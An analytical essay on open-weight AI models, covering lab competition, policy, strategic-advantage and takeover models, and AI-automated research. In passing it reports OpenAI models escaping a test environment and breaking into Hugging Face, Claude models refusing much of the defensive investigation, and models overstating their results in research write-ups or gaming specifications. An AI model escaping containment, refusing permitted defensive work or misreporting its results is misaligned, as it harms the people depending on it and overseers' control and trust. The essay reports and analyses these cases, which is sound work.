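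American companies now publish weights regularly. Besides Amazon and Meta, they include Nvidia with Nemotron, the start-up Thinking Machines with Inkling, and Reflection AI with Beam. Meta claimed first place among them in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Less than seven weeks later, Amazon (2026) reported that its model Ergo beat every other American open model it tested on all seven of its coding benchmarks. The American models remain behind the Chinese leaders on most public tests. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, one of Amazon's seven benchmarks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 63, Ergo 46, Inkling 2 Small 13 and Nemotron 3 Ultra zero. Ergo did beat Kimi K3.1 Pro by 65 to 59 on a set of private coding tasks, but Amazon wrote and ran those itself.

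### What governments and companies want

According to RedMonk, less than a week after Kimi K3's release, the US Treasury secretary and the president's science adviser floated sanctions and a ban on American companies using Chinese models. The industry responded with an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). RedMonk counted 235 signatories by the end of the week, including OpenAI and Google. The letter, which Microsoft hosted in August, also defended ordinary distillation.

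The signatories argue that open weights lower prices, protect customers from dependence on a single supplier and let outside researchers find flaws. They admit that nobody can withdraw a model once it is published and that modified versions are hard to trace. They ask policymakers for more compute for start-ups and researchers and for shared datasets and evaluation tools, and ask them not to impose restrictions prematurely. They don't mention China. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) notes this omission and proposes a stricter policy for Chinese models.

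Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) supports the letter's position and opposes a ban on Chinese models. It compares a ban to American tariffs on Chinese electric cars, which raised prices at home while Chinese makers came to dominate other markets. In September, Williams (2026) warned in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, written for the think tank CSIS, that America's frontier-model strategy could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative. Both papers favor American leadership in AI, so their case for open weights rests largely on competition with China.

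Anthropic did not sign the letter. RedMonk reports that Anthropic objects to the lack of guardrails on powerful open models, and that the company clearly has a commercial incentive too. The objection is strongest for abilities that serve both attack and defence, such as the hacking skill that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview.

Supporters of open weights reply with a case from July 2026, when two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face asked Claude Opus and Fable to help investigate, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like carrying one out. The company then turned to a version of GLM-5.2, which helped. Anthropic could answer that a lab can give vetted defenders a less restricted model without giving it to everyone, but Hugging Face needed help immediately and could run GLM-5.2 without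 anyone's approval.

The American government has so far done little to restrict open weights. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* notes that the American and Chinese AI action plans both call for open models. In August the White House gave companies a framework for voluntary testing of the most capable closed models before release. The framework excludes American open-weight models for now, though they may face review later if their abilities jump, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026). The White House also left open models off its list of 15 critical technologies, according to Stan's *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (2026).

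Washington has preferred limited measures towards Chinese models. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, found in October that the government had not added any Chinese developer to its trade blacklist over distillation (Z.ai was already on it). Instead, Zhou described a mix of bans on government purchases and support for American open models. In November, officials were considering a rule requiring companies to disclose their use of Chinese models. Stronger measures might achieve little against models that are already public. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

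Lambert is less confident that this restraint will last. *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (Lambert, 2026) summarises his July essay "6 months to live for open models", in which he warned that vague federal oversight could soon lead to a clash over frontier open models or a ban on them. There was no ban nearly five months later.

### If the best followers close their models

A follower that stops publishing its weights is still a competitor. Alibaba sells Qwen4-Max for $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens, and the leaders have to compete with those prices whether or not anyone can download the model. Closing a model also doesn't slow its developer's research. A leader worried about being overtaken would have as much reason to hurry as before, and perhaps more, because outsiders find it harder to evaluate a model they can't run themselves.

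Smaller actors would lose much more. The makers of the coding tool Cursor built their Composer 2 model on a version of Kimi, which they could not have done with Qwen4-Max. Other developers would also lose a model they could distil in full. A company that uses Chinese models only on American servers probably wouldn't use a closed one, so the Chinese developer would lose some of the foreign customers it gained by releasing open models.

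Raschka's figures for early December put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the leaders and Ergo 177 days behind. If Moonshot had kept Kimi K3.1 Pro closed, the leaders would still have had a rival that close, but the best model anyone could download might have been as far back as Ergo.

### Signs that open release is continuing

Comparing each developer's best model with the best one whose weights it has published is more useful than counting open models. RedMonk found that 51 percent of the 96 models it tracked were open in some form, but that share could stay the same even if every company held back its best work. In December, Moonshot had published its best model, while Meta and Alibaba each had a better model than any they had published. Alibaba's gap will persist if it publishes only the smaller Qwen4 models.

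A company can also close its models gradually by taking longer to publish them. According to RedMonk, Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after launch, while American companies often take a hundred days or more. Moonshot took twelve days to publish Kimi K3.1 Pro. If it had waited a hundred, the model would have been 152 days behind the frontier on publication instead of 64, and Moonshot would still have counted as an open developer. Licences are worth watching for the same reason, especially for terms that restrict researchers or foreign users as well as large companies.

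Moonshot's and Z.ai's next flagships will be the best test of whether companies still want to publish their weights. An order from Beijing based on the tiered proposal would matter more than either release, because it could stop every Chinese lab from publishing its flagships at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain available, but anyone who wanted a better open model would have to wait for an American or European developer to publish one.

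## Do open weights make capability more even across actors?

When Moonshot publishes a model, everyone who downloads it has the same model as Moonshot, but the leading laboratories still have a better one. How much that difference matters depends on how much advantage a lead of a few months gives, which people were debating well before Kimi or DeepSeek existed.

### Bostrom on the length of a lead

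In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom asked whether one AI project could get far enough ahead to gain a decisive strategic advantage. In Katja Grace's summary for an online reading group on the book (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), the answer depends on how long takeoff lasts. In Bostrom's historical examples, leading technology projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next one. A project with that lead would finish a takeoff lasting days before anyone else began, but in one lasting decades, rivals would go through the same changes almost alongside it.

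Takeoffs of intermediate length are harder to judge. Bostrom pointed out that if progress accelerates during takeoff, a project could start just behind the leader and still be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. Suppose takeoff lasts 18 months and the leader's capability with m months to go is 18/m. A follower on the same path four months behind has a capability of 18/(m + 4), so the leader is ahead by a factor of (m + 4)/m.

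| Months until the leader finishes | Leader | Follower | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 times |
| 6 | 3 | 1.8 | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 9 | 3 | 3 times |
| 0.5 | 36 | 4 | 9 times |

The lag stays at four months and the takeoff lasts more than four times as long, yet the leader ends up far ahead. A lead therefore doesn't have to be longer than the takeoff to be decisive. This result depends on the shape of the curve, which is invented. If capability doubled at a constant rate instead, the leader would be ahead by the same factor at the end as at the beginning.

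Bostrom also thought that a rival who could watch the leader closely would still need months to change its approach. When a member of Grace's reading group asked why someone with access to the leader's code couldn't just run it, another replied that the code might be specific to the leader's hardware, and that the rival might take a while to accept that the leader's technology was better. Published weights remove most of this delay, because anyone with enough hardware can run them at once. But nearly all published weights come from followers, so it is usually the second-best technology that spreads this quickly.

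### Christiano on why rivals stay close

Christiano assumes that a slightly worse but nearly as useful AI always comes before any given AI. This premise also implies that rivals will be close in capability, because others will already have systems almost as strong when the leader builds its next system.

He had argued more specifically, in a guest contribution to Grace's post, that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition. A small group with a better technology will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined, unless its advantage outweighs its small size, and it normally earns more by selling the technology than by keeping it to itself. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold increase in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world. Even that would give it only a modest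 fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries.

The estimate depends heavily on the budget. DeepSeek, a follower, reportedly had chips worth about $1 billion in early 2025. A developer spending $100 billion a year would need only a hundredfold increase to reach the same $10 trillion. That is still a very large jump, but the growth of AI budgets since 2014 has weakened this part of Christiano's argument.

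A reader objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce the whole world, since it could aim at a smaller target such as the armed forces, or steal what others made. Christiano thought governments were more likely to confiscate an economically dominant firm's assets than the firm was to steal the world's resources without serious consequences. He was more worried about a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research capacity abruptly became the most valuable resource, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could suddenly hold 90 percent. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast changes in capability could be decisive, especially if they surprised everyone.

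Grace also quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who in nine years as an AI researcher never saw one reasonable architecture make a huge difference compared with another. Hanson thinks getting many details right matters more. If so, big gaps should be rare, because no single discovery helps very much and a follower can pick up the details one at a time.

### Kokotajlo's reply and his correction

Christiano has compared the future to the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2019) accepted this description but argued that one project could still come to dominate. Using chess ratings as an analogy, he guessed that the Germany of 1939 had roughly a 400-point advantage over the entire world of 1910, which in chess means winning about 90 percent of the time. He argued that several times in the past 300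 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. If progress becomes 10 to 100 times faster, the equivalent of that 30-year lead is only 0.3 to 3 years.

The measured lag of open-weight models, four months, is close to the bottom of that range. If progress were 10 times faster than in the industrial era, a four-month lead would be equivalent to about 3 years of industrial-era progress, which is nowhere near decisive on Kokotajlo's numbers. If progress were 100 times faster, the same lead would be equivalent to 33 years, which is just about decisive on his numbers.

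The historical claim is the weakest part of this argument. Kokotajlo, who says he is no historian, relies mainly on examples of weapons, such as the iron-hulled steamships that made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. But a fleet that can sink any other fleet still can't occupy a continent. The United States had nuclear weapons four years before the Soviet Union but did not conquer it. Members of Grace's reading group disagreed about whether it could have. One thought an immediate attack on Soviet cities might have led to world domination, while another pointed out that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942.

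Kokotajlo also modeled how one project could get so far ahead. In his model, each project decides whether to publish or hoard its discoveries, and it can use everything public as well as its own hoard. The project with the largest hoard is therefore ahead of every other, even if the others combined make far more discoveries. He thought there was at least a 30 percent chance that a single project would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

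In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later acknowledged that this argument had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose the leader has a hoard of 100 ideas that the runner-up lacks, and the runner-up gains 50 ideas a year, so the leader is two years ahead. If everyone's progress then becomes ten times as fast and the hoard stays at 100 ideas, the runner-up needs only about ten weeks to catch up. To remain two years ahead, the leader would need a hoard of 1,000 ideas.

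Whether the hoard grows that much depends on where the leader's ideas come from. Kokotajlo compares the two projects to identical cars accelerating onto a motorway, one three seconds after the other. If each project makes all its own discoveries, the distance between the cars grows, but the second stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas are public, those ideas act like a strong wind that pushes both cars equally and provides most of their acceleration, so the lead in time shrinks dramatically.

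The evidence so far suggests that the capability gap between leaders and followers has widened. Frontier progress has sped up a good deal since early 2024, but followers have stayed around three or four months behind. If the capability gap had stayed the same, that lag should have fallen by about half. Either the leaders produce much of their own acceleration, or followers have become slower at absorbing what the leaders know. The simple model of catching up also produces a wider gap. If the leader's and the follower's own research both become twice as fast and the catch-up rate doesn't change, the lag stays at four months and the capability gap doubles.

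Two of Kokotajlo's other assumptions have held up less well. He expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, but distillation is a kind of leak that software can carry out on a huge scale, as in the campaign that Anthropic attributes to Alibaba. He also expected leading companies to "go quiet" early in the transition and live on investment instead of sales. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly kept selling access to their best models, and followers can distil those models as long as they do. Both companies want to convince Wall Street that their businesses are growing fast, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

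Kokotajlo didn't give up the conclusion entirely. He thought that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough to give a single corporation a decisive advantage. A lead might also reinforce itself, which RAND calls a "decisive economic advantage". Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but he didn't think a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could take control from within, for example by lobbying with the help of AI.

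In his model, if the leader publishes nothing and a follower publishes everything, the leader has all of the follower's ideas as well as its own. The follower's openness can't eliminate the leader's advantage, but it does eliminate the follower's own advantage over everyone else. Whether open weights make capability more even therefore depends on which actors one compares.

### Among the leading laboratories

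Cryptography provides recent evidence that the top two American laboratories are close in capability. According to *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026), published on 5 December, the two companies independently discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods that internet security relies on, while testing unreleased models in recent months. These flaws are mathematical, so anyone able to find them could have done so earlier. Nobody had announced them for decades, and then the two companies found weaknesses of this kind at around the same time.

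A reader of Kokotajlo's *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* distinguished between a broad advantage, across many abilities, and a tall one, in a single important ability. Being the only organisation able to break widely used encryption would be a very clear case of a tall advantage. The companies say these findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the newest American standards, so they don't go that far. Still, neither company was alone in having a model that could make such discoveries, as one would expect from Christiano's argument.

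The companies are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so the gap between the two could be a week or several months. They also don't say whether they found the same weaknesses. The statement covers only two companies that had discoveries to announce. Google may have made similar discoveries without announcing them, or may have made none.

It is also unclear from the statement how far behind everyone else is, but the companies' plans suggest that they don't expect to be the only ones with this ability for long. They warn that "American labs are not the only research labs", and they have moved the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The announcement may also help others, since any laboratory with a strong mathematical model now knows that there is something to find.

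Open weights did not bring these two companies close in capability. Neither publishes its best models, and both were using models that outsiders had not been able to download or even buy access to.

### Between leaders and open-weight developers

Open-weight models trail the public frontier by about four months in general ability and six to seven in hacking. That makes capability fairly even worldwide, but a lag of this size can mean a large gap in a skill that is improving quickly. Epoch AI tests models' visual and spatial reasoning with photographs of IKEA furniture at different stages of assembly. The best score rose from 28 to 80 percent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind. If the rise was steady, that lag amounted to about 36 percentage points, most of the improvement.

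The spread of one hacking skill gives a rough idea of how long a leader keeps a capability to itself. When a software company fixes a security flaw, attackers can study the fix to find the flaw, then target anyone who hasn't yet updated. Anthropic notes that this work used to depend on scarce experts in reverse engineering. On 8 June 2026, Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reported that Claude Mythos Preview had produced working attacks from 8 of 18 Firefox security fixes. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could do similar work on Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users.

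The two reports came out less than five months apart, and Z.ai had released GLM-5.3's weights in August, so the gap between the models may have been shorter. But Anthropic counted individual fixes, while Epoch AI counted six browser releases, so the results don't establish that GLM-5.3 was as good as Mythos Preview. They do show that an open model had acquired a useful version of a skill that a leading lab had considered worth restricting.

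Followers stay this close mainly because of shared methods, falling costs and distillation, whether or not they publish their own weights. Open weights contribute indirectly by letting followers build on each other's work, which helps a lab in sixth place more than one in second.

### Between developers and everyone else

Open release makes by far the largest difference to people who don't develop models, and the change is sudden. As soon as the weights come out, anyone can copy them, and the developer permanently loses control over who can use the model and for what.

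A company that sells access can spread the same change over months. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" threshold in cybersecurity. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to release the model broadly but initially limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers. If the testers found a serious problem, OpenAI could delay the next stage or withdraw the model. A developer of open weights can do all its testing before release, but it can't withdraw the weights afterward. Özcan and colleagues cite research showing that even well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards when they train it further.

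The release of Kimi K3.1 Pro gives an idea of how large these jumps are. If no other open model had overtaken Kimi K3 by then, the release cut the lag from about 195 days to 64, giving people who depend on downloadable models about 131 days of frontier progress overnight. If the length of the tasks that models can do doubles every 3.6 months, it grows by a factor of 2.3 in 131 days. Some of those people had already used the model through Moonshot's API, but Moonshot could have cut off their access.

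For people without access to closed models, progress comes in steps even when the frontier improves smoothly. The steps get larger if open developers release less often, or if frontier progress speeds up while their release schedule stays the same.

Sudden access matters most for capabilities that can be used for harm, because defenders adapt gradually. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and more than 100 other companies signed an open letter warning that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The signatories expected AI to make sophisticated attacks cheaper and available to more people. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 produced attacks for about $1,000 per Firefox release. A small criminal group could afford that, and it would not need any company's approval to do the work.

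Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from the model's training data so that its release wouldn't make more advanced hacking skills freely available. Moonshot compared the model with a version trained on the uncut data, using its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

| Open-weight model | Tasks solved |
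|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts (not released) | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The score rose by 48 points from one Kimi model to the next and would have risen by 57 without the cuts, so Moonshot prevented about a sixth of the increase. Much of the rest probably comes from general programming skill, which Moonshot couldn't remove without ruining the product. Removing the material from training should be harder to reverse than teaching a model to refuse, because less of the skill is left in the model to recover. But someone with suitable data could still restore it by training the model further.

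DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which is also an open-weight model, did better on Moonshot's test than the Kimi model that Moonshot released. The public can use whichever open model is most capable for a given purpose, so one developer's restraint achieves little unless the others do the same.

### Why equal weights are not equal power

Everyone who downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the same file, but few can run it on their own machines. Its nearly 3 trillion parameters take up about 1.5 terabytes even when compressed to half a byte each, enough to fill 47 consumer graphics cards with 32 gigabytes of memory each. Most people will rent the model from a cloud company and depend on that company's prices and rules. Smaller models that fit on one card do reach a given level of frontier performance within about a year, so private use also spreads, but more slowly than the release of the largest weights would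 suggest.

Actors who can run the model differ in how many copies they can run. An actor with compute C can run C/c copies if each copy needs compute c. Publishing the weights gives everyone the same quality of copy but doesn't change C. Suppose a large company has 10,000 times as much compute as a university department. If the department can run 100 copies, the company can run a million. If each copy does the work of one programmer, the department gains a good-sized software team, and the company gains more programmers than it could have hired.

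Mowshowitz argues in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that if AI can do most or all labour, the amount of AI labour an actor can run becomes a main factor in its economic power, much as the size of the workforce is today. Open weights would then let more actors use AI labour, but whoever owned the most chips would still have most of it. The leading laboratories would also be running better models than the public ones.

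Soon after a US executive order of October 2023 asked for views on open models, CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, wrote that many actors lack the compute to use, adapt or experiment with these models rigorously and at scale. Some of the people who care most about innovation therefore think the benefits of openness are exaggerated. CSET also listed a more even distribution of power in the industry as a potential benefit, since more people can do research without relying on a few large companies. Both points can be true, because a department that can run only 100 copies of an open model is still much better off than it was with none.

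Compute matters more for some tasks than for others. Running a research programme or an army of drones takes many copies of a model working for a long time, so a company running a million copies has an overwhelming advantage. Finding one way into one network may take a single copy and a modest budget. A richer attacker can try more targets, but a poorer one that finds a hospital with an unpatched system can do about as much damage there. Open weights therefore come closest to equalising power in tasks where one success is enough, and many of those tasks are harmful.

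The number of copies also doesn't measure any one actor's strength. Grace points out that all the instances of an AI could together be far more capable than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, because different parties might control them. Open weights make divided control more likely, because thousands of organisations can run an open model for their own purposes, and no one can direct them all.

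Bostrom suggested that openness could also make capability less even. If most of the insights needed for superintelligence were public, a small team could add the last one and suddenly be ahead of everyone else. Open weights put more teams in a position to do this. But a small team could exploit its discovery only if the final step needed little compute, or if it could get the chips before a larger laboratory worked out what it had done.

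## Will AI that does AI research widen the gap?

Leading laboratories increasingly use their own models to build the next ones, often before anyone outside has access to them. If a better model speeds up its owner's research, a lead in capability becomes a lead in research speed, which then extends the lead in capability. 祁 thinks this could end the pattern in which Chinese laboratories stayed a few months behind. Until recently, every improvement in American models also gave followers a better model to distil from. American companies are now trying to block distillation while using their own models more internally.

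Francis (2026), who runs an AI company that serves police forces, made a stronger version of the argument in Palladium magazine. Rivals soon matched atomic weapons and stealth technology, but Francis thinks the first country to achieve recursive self-improvement might keep its advantage permanently, because each model would train a stronger successor. Francis suggests that the US government help pay for the best models and keep their full capabilities from the public, so that foreign developers could distil only weaker versions.

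But followers can automate their research too. They can use Kimi K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3 to work on their training code, or rent a stronger model from a company that sells access. 祁 finds it hard to imagine a company leaving research to people once a competitor has used AI to double its efficiency. Ways of working with AI can also leak. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment partly by arguing that rivals could learn from the details.

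### How much AI speeds up research

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish how much of their research AI performs. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured this share for itself. The company took about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator rated AI's role in it from none to full autonomy.

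By this measure, Claude led about 26 percent of the work in August 2026, up from under 1 percent in February. "Led" means it did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. AI was at least a collaborator in over 90 percent of the work, but did none of it with full autonomy.

Anthropic used its own model to rate that model's contribution, and a share of tasks doesn't measure speed. If AI took over 26 percent of researchers' work and changed nothing else, they would get only 1.35 times as much done (1/0.74). Any larger gain has to come from the tasks people still lead.

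METR measured speed more directly. Between 12 August and 29 October it studied Anthropic's internal records, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other laboratories' models.

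METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now they try far more. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. But they disagreed about how much of the speedup came from AI, and one said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

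Including unreleased models changes this estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no lasting change of pace. The faster pace continues when the unreleased models are included. Followers who judge the leader by its releases may therefore underestimate how fast it is moving.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist gives a less alarming explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's models started to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, long before AI agents were much help with research. Anthropic's models had no such speedup until late 2025. Each company has therefore sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later, in which case its acceleration was partly catching up.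 Epoch AI likewise reports that the best public score has risen steadily, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI are redacted, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is better.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, found a much sharper change at OpenAI. It used OpenAI's figures on how badly 13 of its base models, going back to GPT-3.5, predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code. This prediction error, called loss, fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast.

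OpenAI may have been making up for lost time. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then in about March 2026 produced a model, Spud, that combined two years of ordinary human research. In this account, larger training runs followed quickly because OpenAI already had the compute. gw doesn't claim this is definitely true, but calls it "the null hypothesis to beat".

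The sevenfold figure also doesn't mean that capability is growing seven times as fast, because, as Kaplan stresses, pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning. General capability indices show no break in trend to match the one in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an AI-written summary in Swedish, reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use additional output.

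AI has done much worse at inventing methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked models to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention that they had never seen. In this training technique, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated the results. Two newer models that had already seen the technique did better but still did not match it.

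This tests only one invention, but it suggests that the speedup at Anthropic comes mainly from AI carrying out people's ideas faster. On narrower problems, the best models have begun to contribute ideas of their own. *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* compares models at training a small image classifier as quickly as possible. Fable introduced new ideas, whereas the slightly older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly adjusted settings, for example by cutting training from 10.5 passes through the data to between 9 and 9.75. A follower whose best model was at the older level would have had AI that was good at tuning settings but not at finding new ideas.

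METR's assessment and Anthropic's automation figures cover one American company, and don't show how far Moonshot, Z.ai or DeepSeek have automated their research. They do give a sense of how much a few months' delay could matter. Suppose a follower organises its work as Anthropic does but uses models four months behind, so that in August it was where Anthropic had been in April. Claude's share of the work at Anthropic rose from 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. In April it would have been about 9 percent if it rose in a straight line, or about 3 percent if it grew by the same factor every month. In either case, AI would have led far less of the follower's research in August than of Anthropic's.

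A direct comparison would give leading and following models the same research task. Prime Intellect includes open-weight models in a public test of this kind, in which agents try to train a small language model to a set standard in as few steps as possible. The agents start from a method that takes 3,290 steps and are told only that a better one exists. The latest claimed record is 2,600 steps. But such a test would compare only the models, leaving out the advantage a laboratory gets from having more chips.

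### What extra research effort buys

Researchers who work ten times as fast don't improve models ten times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, starts from METR's estimate that progress has doubled and works out how much faster the research labour must have become. Overall progress comes partly from more training compute and partly from better methods. If methods supplied a share m of the old growth and compute keeps growing as before, methods must improve by a factor of

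1 + 1/m

for total growth to double. That is 3 if methods supplied half of the old growth and 2.5 if they supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.

Finding better methods in turn takes both labour and experiments. In the simplest model that Cotra considers, the two matter equally:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute).

When experiment compute grows no faster than before, making research 2 to 3 times as productive requires 4 to 9 times as much labour. Sustaining that pace takes still more labour, because new ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra's very uncertain estimate is a tenfold speedup of labour. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported a similar twelvefold speedup, but the polls are too weak to confirm Cotra's estimate.

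The same formula implies that automation could hurt followers with few chips. Suppose a follower has as many human researchers as the leader but a tenth of its compute. When people do the research, the follower's output is √(1 × 0.1), or 32 percent of the leader's. If AI does the research, the amount of labour also depends on compute, which limits how many copies a company can run. The follower then has a tenth of both inputs and produces 10 percent as much. Talented staff, who now partly make up for a shortage of chips, would matter less.

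The strength of this effect depends on what limits research. If experiments are the main constraint, extra AI labour helps no one much, and the gap depends on chips much as it did before. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* lists compute limits and the need for data from real-world experiments as possible bottlenecks, and adds that there may be others nobody has noticed because they aren't slowing progress yet. METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

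Automated research might accelerate by itself even with a fixed stock of chips. In 2025, Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and others at the research group Forethought examined this possibility, which they call a software intelligence explosion. Their analysis centers on r, the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency for each doubling of cumulative research effort. More efficient software lets the same chips do more research. If r is above 1, this extra effort outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas and progress speeds up, while if r is below 1, progress slows down. They thought r could plausibly be above 1, although the computing power needed for experiments and the time needed to train models might hold progress back.

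If an actor stays a constant number of months behind the leader, r determines whether that lag becomes more or less serious. In the table, the leader's first doubling after full automation takes four months, and the follower goes through the same stages four months later. The changes in doubling time are invented.

| Returns to research | Time for each new doubling | Leader's advantage after 4 months | Leader's advantage after 16 months |
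|---|---|---|---|
| r below 1 | 25% longer than the last | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| r equal to 1 | Same as the last | 2 times | 2 times |
| r above 1 | 20% shorter than the last | 2 times | 8.6 times |

A follower can thus stay the same number of months behind the leader and still become much weaker relative to it, but only if returns are high. A real follower would probably do worse than the table shows, because having fewer chips would make each stage take longer. But it could also learn from the leader.

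### If both speed up, or only the leader does

The simple catch-up model allows for that learning. In the table, a is the leader's growth, b is the growth from the follower's own research, and s is the catch-up rate. The result depends on whose research AI speeds up and what happens to the catch-up rate.

| Case | a | b | s | Gap | Leader ahead by a factor of | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
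| Baseline | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 1.9 | 4 months |
| Both double their own growth | 4 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 3.8 | 4 months |
| Only the leader doubles | 4 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 7.4 | 6 months |
| Only the leader doubles, and the catch-up rate halves | 4 | 1 | 0.75 | 4 | 55 | 12 months |
| Both double, and so does the catch-up rate | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 1.9 | 2 months |

Equal speedups leave the lag at four months, but if only the leader doubles its growth, the lag settles at six months and the gap triples. The 12-month case matches 祁's worry that AI will speed up the leader just as less of its knowledge gets out. The two-month case is possible because AI that helps with research should also help a follower read papers, reproduce results and test what it has learned.

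These are long-run figures, and it takes time to tell from the lag which case applies. Suppose only the leader doubles. The lag first dips to 3.4 months, because the follower has more to learn and climbs through the leader's old levels faster than the leader did. After six months the gap has doubled, but the lag is only back to about four months, so an evaluator who tracked only the lag would have seen little sign of the change. After a year the lag is about five months.

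Growth may also keep rising as models improve. Suppose that each developer's growth rises by k for every unit of its own capability, because better models do better research. Then

dx/dt = a − b − (s − k)x,

where x is the gap, and a and b are now the growth rates without this feedback. As long as k is smaller than s, the gap settles at (a − b)/(s − k). If k is larger, the gap grows without limit, as Francis expects.

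A rough value for k comes from how quickly the leader's growth rate is rising. If that rate doubles over a year, as METR's central estimate might suggest for Anthropic, k is about 0.7 (the natural logarithm of 2). With the baseline catch-up rate of 1.5, the gap would settle at about 1.2, nearly twice its original size. It would keep widening without settling only if the leader's growth rate doubled at least every five and a half months. But if the growth rate doubled yearly and the leader halved the catch-up rate to 0.75, for example by stopping distillation and leaks, the feedback would nearly cancel out what followers learned and the gap would widen for years.

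All of this depends on a catch-up rate that nobody has measured. One doubling of growth needn't lead to another. Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, which would leave followers very little time to learn from the leader.

### Signs of a wider gap in late 2026

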